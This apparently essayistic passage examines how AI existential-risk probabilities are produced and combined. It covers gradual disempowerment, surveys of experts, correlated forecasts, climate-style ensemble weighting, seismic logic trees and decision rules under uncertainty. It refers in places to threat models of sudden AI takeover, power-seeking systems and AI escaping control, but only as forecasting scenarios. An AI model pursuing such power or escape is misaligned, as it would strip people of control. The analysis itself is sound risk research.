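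Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" hypothesis is that very powerful AI causes an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or ruins its future. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

She illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made it hard to know what is true, criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

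*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of control that could happen without a final shock or an AI that wants power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will have less reason to do what people want.

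Competition would push companies and countries in this direction even if nobody intended the result. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to fix one problem can also worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that get their revenue from oil and can therefore ignore their citizens.

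Humans could permanently lose their influence even if every AI system did what its users asked. Eventually people might be unable to afford land, energy or food, or they might live comfortably but have no real say in their future. Kulveit and colleagues consider this permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe.

### Did earlier estimates leave out the slow routes?

People had thought of slow catastrophes well before these papers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that evolution might gradually erode human values, and Christiano, who described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw "an additional 50% chance" that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all earlier work assumed a sudden event. The slow routes are therefore neglected possibilities,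 like the lithium at Castle Bravo, rather than unconceived ones.

Whether an estimate includes a possibility depends first on the question asked. Between 2012 and 2014, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people with various claims to be AI experts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the average probability they gave for existential catastrophe was 18 percent overall, but 6 and 8 percent in the two more technical groups. Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and the question did not specify how any of them would come about. The 2023 AI Impacts survey also asked about an outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The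 table compares these questions with others from earlier sections.

| Source of the estimate | Would a slow loss of human control count? |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | Only if AI systems seek power |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Yes, if it is an existential catastrophe and follows the arrival of high-level machine intelligence |
| AI Impacts surveys | Yes, if the outcome is about as bad as extinction |
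| XPT and LEAP questions about mass deaths | Only if about a tenth of humanity dies within five years |
| Adversarial collaboration of 2023 | Only if humanity dies out, or its population or economy collapses |

The largest surveys of researchers therefore didn't exclude the slow routes, so not all p(doom) estimates leave them out. The questions about mass deaths omit them most clearly. A decline in which billions of people die over fifty years could fail the five-year test, and a comfortable world where people have permanently lost their influence would fail it too.

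A question can include a possibility that respondents don't think of. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be responsible. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports the answers of 75 people. On average, they gave each of five named scenarios, including Christiano's slow-rolling one, a probability of 15 to 18 percent, and gave "other scenarios" 25 percent. Some respondents explained what they meant by "other scenarios", and most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up.

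In the same survey, 69 percent said they had lowered their probability for a quick takeover by a single hostile AI since their first year in the field. They may now think other scenarios are more likely to happen first. If so, a person's p(doom) could have stayed the same for years while the scenarios it was based on changed.

Experts do pick slower dangers among their main worries when they see them on a list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts could each pick the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, but 23.5 percent chose power centralisation and 21.6 percent chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. These answers cover harm within five years and don't show how much the slower dangers would add to the same experts' p(doom) estimates. To measure that, researchers would have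 to ask some people for an estimate before they read about the slower dangers and others afterwards.

### Ways for things to go well

Forecasters can also overlook reasons for hope. If an argument for catastrophe needs six premises, humanity might survive because one of them is false, and anyone who goes through the argument will consider those six possibilities. Forecasters can more easily miss something that would help even if all six premises are true.

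For example, AI could protect humanity from other dangers. Critch and Krueger write in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that safe AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. This would lower the total risk to humanity without lowering the probability that AI itself causes a disaster. Someone who uses p(doom) alone to decide whether to build AI will leave this benefit out.

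The slow scenarios may also omit ways for people to fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow as more people lose work, and points out that the workers at risk now include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence together, because Europe, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

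Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think that AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they have any effect, and that countries which give up the economic benefits of AI could lose power to those that don't. Machine-breakers also failed to stop the power loom. But Jedlička is right that a forecast should give some probability to successful resistance. He also warns that conflict between supporters and opponents of AI could become dangerous in itself, perhaps before very powerful AI exists, so the omission doesn't clearly make the estimates too high or too low.

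Competition between AI systems is similarly uncertain. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI will intensify competition until it harms everyone, and the reply that nobody knows how AI will affect the many kinds of competition.

### Don't forecasters already allow for surprises?

A careful forecaster could object that p(doom) is supposed to account for everything, including the chance that the forecaster's reasoning is wrong. Bostrom has recommended this approach. Ord and colleagues' formula corrects the result of an argument, so if a forecaster has already allowed for faulty reasoning, adding the formula's second term would count the same uncertainty twice.

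This is a good objection, but forecasters seldom say how much probability they have reserved for surprises. Suppose two people both give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. One puts 9 points on a sudden takeover and 1 on all other catastrophes, while the other puts 2 on a takeover and 8 on the rest. If new research rules out a sudden takeover, the first person's estimate should drop to about 1 percent and the second's only to about 8 percent, a difference nobody could have predicted from the original figures.

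Forecasters can set aside some probability for possibilities they haven't listed, as in Samotsvety's separate entry for surprises and the 2020 survey's "other" option, but they can't calculate how much to set aside. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself flawed, because this would take a further argument, which could also be flawed. Forecasters therefore have to guess, and those who know the same examples may all guess too low.

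### Are the estimates too poorly grounded to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They wouldn't trust the estimates even if everyone agreed on 10 percent, because they think nobody has a sound way to produce such a number.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of events similar to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen many small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without records or a theory, the estimates are only "feelings dressed up as numbers". Averaging them doesn't help if most forecasters share the same biases.

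A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

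They therefore think governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates, because people who lose freedom or money are entitled to a justification they could reasonably accept. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that whoever proposes the restrictions must justify them.

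*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a general answer to such doubts, using the example of the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger before it broke apart in 1986. They had no large trials to draw on either, so their case differs from AI only in degree. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgments.

A reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

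Their criticism is a convincing reason not to treat 3 percent and 6 percent as different measurements, but a less convincing one to act as if the risk were low, since a low estimate has no better foundation. It would apply even if forecasters found every missing possibility, because they would still have to guess how likely each one was.

### Why the route matters even when the total is right

Another reader of the essay pointed out that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't show. Suppose everyone correctly estimates the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent but thinks all of it comes from a sudden takeover. They would expect a precaution that halves the risk of a takeover to lower the total by 5 percentage points. If only 2 of the 10 points actually come from a takeover and the other 8 from gradual disempowerment, the precaution lowers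 the total by 1 point.

Researchers who fear a sudden takeover test whether AI systems deceive people or could escape control. These tests would do little about people slowly losing influence to AI systems that do exactly what their users ask. To address that slow loss, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, taxing income from AI and making democratic institutions faster and stronger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly places much of the work after AI is in use, in managing its spread through society and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

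A precaution against one danger can increase another. Allowing only a few closely supervised companies to build powerful AI might make a rogue system less likely, but it could also concentrate power, which Grey and Segerie list among the harms that could build up gradually. A broad definition of catastrophe can obscure these conflicts. The 2020 survey counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, including cases where people had used too little AI. One commenter objected that nobody could use a single probability for all of these to decide whether to stop AI research or spend more on it.

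## What can be done with estimates that share assumptions?

Anyone making decisions about AI today must work with estimates that share arguments, data and sources. Climate scientists, earthquake researchers and economists have developed methods for handling similar sets of estimates. Some methods only change how people combine existing estimates, while others require new models, new surveys or a different way of making decisions. Nobody designed these methods for an event that will happen at most once, and all of them work less well for AI risk.

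### Giving near-copies less weight

If two climate models are almost the same, it makes sense to count them as little more than one. Knutti and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2017, which Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, include in their review of such methods. It uses two kinds of distance, one between each model and the observations and one between each pair of models. The weight of model i is

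w_i = exp(−D_i²/a²) / (1 + sum of exp(−S_ij²/b²) over all other models j).

D_i is the distance between the model's results and the observations, and S_ij is the distance between its results and those of model j. Researchers choose the constants a and b, which set how quickly the weight changes with each distance. The top of the fraction shrinks as a model's results get further from the observations. Each term in the sum is a similarity score, which is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for very different ones. If a model has two exact copies, the formula divides its weight by 3, so the three together count as one.

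Suppose five people forecast the year when AI will first design a computer chip without human help. Three of them extend the same published trend and say 2030, 2031 and 2032. The other two each use their own method and say 2040 and 2050. Nobody knows the right answer yet, so we can use only the denominator of the fraction. The table shows the result for different similarity scores among the three trend forecasts, with a score of 0 for every other pair.

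| Similarity of the three trend forecasts | Weight of each | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1 | 2037 | 2032 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2039 | 2040 |
| 1 (copies) | 1/3 | 2040 | 2040 |

Giving the three forecasts the combined weight of one moves the median eight years later. The new median isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since the trend may be better evidence than either of the other methods. Weighting only stops one source from counting three times. If all five people share a mistake, such as ignoring a coming shortage of electricity, weighting won't remove it.

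Weighting has helped climate scientists in some cases. Katzenberger and colleagues cite studies in which averaging only a well-chosen subset of models reduced the error for air temperature by roughly 10 to 20 percent. In another study, weighting lowered the projected warming because some of the models that projected the most warming had matched observations less well.

The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the weights, however. Abramowitz and colleagues describe an attempt to pick the best subset of models. The choice changed with nearly every detail, including the variable, the time period and even the set of temperature observations used. They also show why distance between models can mislead. Two models that give similar results may look like copies, but if the observations lie between them, they may be similar because both are right.

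There is no agreed way to measure how similar two AI catastrophe estimates are, and the obvious method, comparing the numbers, works badly. It would treat the two forecasters in the first section as unrelated even though they used the same four-step argument, and it would treat two people who reach 10 percent by completely different reasoning as copies. Weighting estimates by how far they are from the others would also favor extreme ones just because few people agree with them.

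It would be better to measure the distance between estimates by where they come from, much as some climate scientists prefer to compare models' code. Each line of argument could get one share of the weight, split among its supporters' estimates. But someone would have to decide whether Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' review of his six premises are one line of argument or two, and that decision would change the result.

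The top of the fraction is even harder to estimate, because there are no observations of the outcome. Forecasters' records on AI progress could be used instead, but too few questions have resolved. Abramowitz and colleagues mention a rough rule that fitting weights takes about ten data points per model. By that rule, giving each of the XPT's 169 participants a separate weight would take about 1,700 resolved questions, and only 38 had resolved by September 2025. Katzenberger and colleagues also warn that weighting can favour models with mainstream results and penalise outliers that might be informative.

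### Treating the range as less certain

A simpler remedy is to keep the range of estimates but trust it less. The IPCC did this in its fifth climate assessment, published in 2013. The chapter on future warming, *Long-term Climate Change*, gives the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the CMIP5 models. Taken at face value, this range would have a 90 percent chance of containing the real warming. The IPCC called it only "likely", which on its scale means a probability of at least 66 percent. According to a note to the IPCC's results, reprinted by GreenFacts, the lower probability allows for additional uncertainties and for different levels of confidence in the models.

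The IPCC had evidence for this particular step. It had separately assessed the transient climate response, the warming reached by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. The range it judged likely matched the models' 5 to 95 percent range, so it also treated the 5 to 95 percent range of the models' warming projections as the likely range.

For the scenario with the highest emissions, the models' range was 2.6 to 4.8 degrees of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The IPCC didn't replace this with a wider range. But if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and the original range has exactly a 66 percent chance of containing the true value, a 90 percent range would be about 1.72 times as wide, running from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees.

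The same widening has a large effect on AI timelines. Suppose the middle 90 percent of forecasts for some achievement lie between 2 and 32 years from now. Widening this range by the same amount in ordinary years would put its lower end almost nine years in the past, so it makes more sense to work with ratios. The middle of the range is then 8 years, and each end differs from it by a factor of 4. Widening raises that factor to about 11, so the range runs from about nine months to 87 years.

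Such a range better reflects the uncertainty if the forecasters share an error, but it may be too wide to help someone plan. It's also still centred on 8 years. If everyone has relied on a trend that is about to slow down, the forecasts should be later, and widening them in both directions only partly corrects for this. AI has no equivalent of the IPCC's separate assessment to show whether 1.72 is the right factor, so borrowing it from climate science would be arbitrary.

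Widening the range of p(doom) estimates changes almost nothing when they already run from near zero to 99 percent, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. Lowering our confidence that the range contains the right probability doesn't help either. If we were only 66 percent confident, we would have to assign the other 34 percent to the tiny gaps at either end.

Widening a range out of modesty can also change the estimate itself. Suppose someone considers 0.1, 1 and 9 percent equally credible, which gives an average of about 3.4 percent. In odds, the outer two values are each about a factor of 10 from the middle one. Widening the range by the IPCC's step increases that factor to about 53, which gives roughly 0.02, 1 and 35 percent. The average, which is the person's overall probability of catastrophe, more than triples to 12 percent, even though the middle value is the same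 and nobody has learned anything new about AI.

### Varying the models on purpose

Besides weighting or widening existing estimates, researchers can create new ones designed to cover the uncertainty. Climate scientists do this with perturbed-parameter ensembles. Stainforth and colleagues used one and found climate sensitivities far outside the range of the main models.

Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles*. Researchers typically run the model 5 to 10 times for each setting they vary. They then train an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in for the model, to predict its output with other values. This lets them estimate the results of millions of versions and rule out those that disagree too much with observations.

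Carslaw and colleagues argue for varying the settings of a single model more often, and report that this can produce about as much spread as a collection of models. The method can also reveal faults in a model's structure, which are probably present if no combination of settings reproduces what happened in the real world.

Carlsmith uses a small version of this method when he gives high and low values for his six premises. Anyone could try thousands of combinations of values in seconds, without an emulator, but we have no observations of catastrophe to rule any of them out.

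Earthquake researchers have a procedure for covering different model structures as well as different settings. The designers of a nuclear plant need to know how likely the ground is to shake with a given strength, but experts disagree about where earthquakes will occur and how their waves travel. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), sponsored by American government agencies and the electricity industry, published guidance on using expert judgment in such studies. The committee recommended that a study represent the centre, body and range of the informed technical community's views. Later guidance refers instead to the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations.

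The later wording requires more than a collection of published models. The centre is where the best-supported interpretations lie, the body is where most of the probability belongs, and the range extends to interpretations that are unlikely but still defensible. Published models may all lie near the centre, for the same reason that thirty doctors' best guesses leave out an early death. Some seismologists therefore start from one well-understood model and scale its predictions up and down until they cover the range the evidence allows, including predictions that no published model makes.

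SSHAC also separates two jobs that the same people often do at once. Proponents argue for a particular model. Evaluators question the proponents, must consider every model impartially (including any they built themselves) and then assign each a weight. They arrange the models in a logic tree, in which each fork is a choice between models and each path from start to finish gives one estimate of the hazard. In the more elaborate studies, a panel of reviewers watches the whole process and can object while there is still time to change it.

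Engineers have used the procedure for nuclear sites in several countries. The most thorough studies take years. Severe earthquakes are so rare at any one site that nobody can check the final probabilities directly, but the evaluators have recordings of many smaller earthquakes, which help them decide which interpretations are defensible.

A comparable study of AI risk would have to vary the form of the argument. Its logic tree might have forks for who or what causes the harm (AI systems that seek power, people who misuse AI, or a gradual loss of influence), whether the safeguards tend to fail together, and how society responds to early accidents. The table shows how much one such fork can matter when every version starts from a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in the first year.

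| What happens after the first year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|
| The risk stays at 1% a year | 39% |
| The risk stays at 1% for five years in total, then ends | 5% |
| The risk halves every year as people learn | 2% |
| The risk halves every year, but there is also a separate 10% chance of a slow catastrophe | 12% |

Two people who agree that the risk next year is 1 percent could therefore differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates over fifty years, and arguing about the 1 percent wouldn't explain why. A list like this also shows which structures nobody has used. If most published estimates assume that the danger ends after a short transition, someone can work out what follows if it continues.

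Averaging the four rows would treat them as equally likely without any reason. The evaluators would have to weigh them, with much less evidence to base the weights on than seismologists have. AI researchers also disagree about which arguments are defensible at all. If the evaluators all came from the community that produced most of the existing estimates, they might include new branches in the tree but give most of the weight to familiar ones.

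### Collecting estimates so that dependence shows

Better surveys can record where an estimate came from, though they can't make people forget what they have read. The easiest improvement is to ask people for their own estimates before any discussion and publish these alongside their final answers. The students in Zurich shared errors even before they saw one another's answers, so the first estimates won't be fully independent. Comparing them with the final answers would at least show how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

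Surveys could also ask respondents to name the people they deferred to. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post that introduced the 2022 deference survey, suggests that people do this whenever they give a date. They might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's biological anchors model without checking its assumptions, or admit "I honestly don't know who to defer to". The risk, according to the post, is that everyone treats everyone else's view as new evidence when all of these views come from perhaps ten people.

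People don't always know when they are deferring. One reader of the post pointed out that when someone gives technical reasons for an early date, listeners may think they are judging the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. They also seldom hear the counterarguments the speaker left out. The post's author correctly replied that being persuaded by an argument isn't deference, but a listener who hears only one side can still adopt the speaker's mistake. A survey should therefore ask respondents which arguments and data influenced them most, as well as which people.

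Another reader mentioned "anti-deference", in which people move away from a view because they distrust whoever holds it. If many forecasters dismiss the same critic, their errors can become correlated even though none of them copied another's number. Asking forecasters whom they trust would not reveal this.

Readers have also found that people often don't say what their estimates are based on. One reader spent a year asking others where their timelines came from and got few useful replies. A survey can require an answer, but some people will claim their estimates are more independent than they are.

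A third reader suggested an experiment that would rely less on what people say about themselves. Researchers would ask participants for a probability, show them somebody else's, and ask again. The size of the change would show how much weight they give to that person. The researchers could measure influence that people don't notice by varying whether the second number comes from a well-known expert, an expert in another field or a member of the public.

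Organisers can also reduce dependence by choosing participants who follow different lines of argument. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.6 among people who follow the same line and are unrelated across lines. Ten people from one line then have an effective number of about 1.6, while ten people split evenly across five lines have an effective number of about 6.3.

To recruit equal numbers of people for each argument, the organisers would have to classify the arguments before inviting anyone, and they could still overlook one that nobody they know holds. They would also have to avoid reporting the average as what experts think, because an argument with two supporters would get as many places as one with two thousand. Equal representation helps cover the possibilities, but it doesn't measure how good each argument is.

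Finally, researchers could ask experts questions that will resolve within a year or two, then test whether pairs who share a source make more correlated errors than pairs who don't. Events that surprise everyone will produce some correlation in both kinds of pair, so a higher correlation among experts who share a source would suggest that the source, or something else they have in common, leads them to make the same mistakes.

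Measuring the correlation between forecasters' errors would take many questions. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.4 over 38 questions, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Combining many pairs would narrow that range, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because all the forecasters answer the same questions. Two people who make the same mistakes about test scores may still think independently about whether AI will seek power. The measurement would be most useful for AI timelines, where the questions that resolve are closest to the ones people want answered.

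### Making decisions without a single probability

If the evidence doesn't support a single estimate, decision-makers can use a set of probabilities instead. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes how economists do this. They call a quantity partially identified when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a set of values rather than a single one.

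Surveys with missing answers are the simplest case. Suppose 10 percent of the people invited to a survey reply, and 77 percent of them agree with a statement. Field's survey of AI experts had similar figures for one statement. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, they might all disagree or all agree, so the share of agreement among everyone invited lies between 7.7 and 97.7 percent. Inviting more people doesn't narrow this range if nine out of ten still don't reply. To get a single figure, researchers usually assume that those who replied resemble those who didn't, but Manski thinks this assumption is seldom credible.

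He calls the trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", because stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust. But the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, later decided its results were too large to be useful.

People can sometimes choose well even when estimates vary widely. In 2021 Manski and two colleagues treated each of several climate models as possibly correct and looked for a climate policy that wouldn't turn out much worse than the best available one, whichever model was right.

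Suppose a regulator will approve an AI project only if it adds at most a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. This limit is hypothetical, as the sources discussed here contain none like it. It makes sense if the project brings 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, because the expected gain from approval is then 1 − 100p, where p is the probability of catastrophe, and the gain from rejection is 0. The regulator doesn't know p but has a range it considers credible.

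Manski describes three common rules for such a choice. The first is to put probabilities on the possible values and maximise the expected gain. The second, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The third, minimax regret, is to compare each option with what would have been best if the regulator had known p, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table shows the results of these rules for two ranges, along with those of a fourth rule, under which an option is chosen only if every value in the range supports it.

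| Rule | p is between 0.1% and 1.5% | p is between 0.1% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, with all values equally likely | Approve | Reject |
| Maximin | Reject | Reject |
| Minimax regret | Approve | Reject |
| Every value must agree | No verdict | No verdict |

With the narrower range, minimax regret and maximin lead to different decisions, even though both use the same limit and the same evidence. If p is 1.5 percent, approving the project loses 0.5 units compared with rejecting it. If p is 0.1 percent, rejecting it gives up a gain of 0.9 units. Minimax regret favours approval because 0.5 is less than 0.9, while maximin favours rejection because approval could lead to a loss.

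The choice of average can determine whether a set of estimates exceeds a legal limit. If the limit is 1 percent and four forecasters give estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 20 percent, the median (0.1 percent) is below the limit but the mean (5.1 percent) is above it. Unless the law specifies how to combine the estimates, whoever combines them decides whether the limit is exceeded.

With the wider range, the first three rules all reject the project, because its possible loss of 19 units is much larger than the possible gain. This supports the complaint that very wide sets lead either to no verdict or to extreme caution. These rules would reject any project that one credible forecaster gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so the most important decision would be whose forecasts count as credible. Caution also doesn't clearly favor either option if rejecting the project has dangers of its own.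 If AI might prevent a terrible pandemic, both options have a catastrophic worst case, and the regulator must compare two sets of doubtful probabilities.

In some situations minimax regret offers a compromise. Doctors who don't know which of two treatments is better can give each to some of their patients, which limits the harm from choosing wrongly. Under the same formula, about 64 percent of the project with the narrower range would go ahead. But splitting works for patients because one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, and a global catastrophe can't be confined to 64 percent of humanity. A smaller version of the project would help only if its risk shrank along with its size.

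A regulator who uses a set of probabilities still needs to find out what the estimates share. Manski acknowledges that decision theory starts from a list of known possibilities and doesn't deal with unconceived alternatives. If every probability in the regulator's set comes from the power-seeking argument, the set leaves out a gradual loss of human influence, and none of the rules in the table will correct for that omission.
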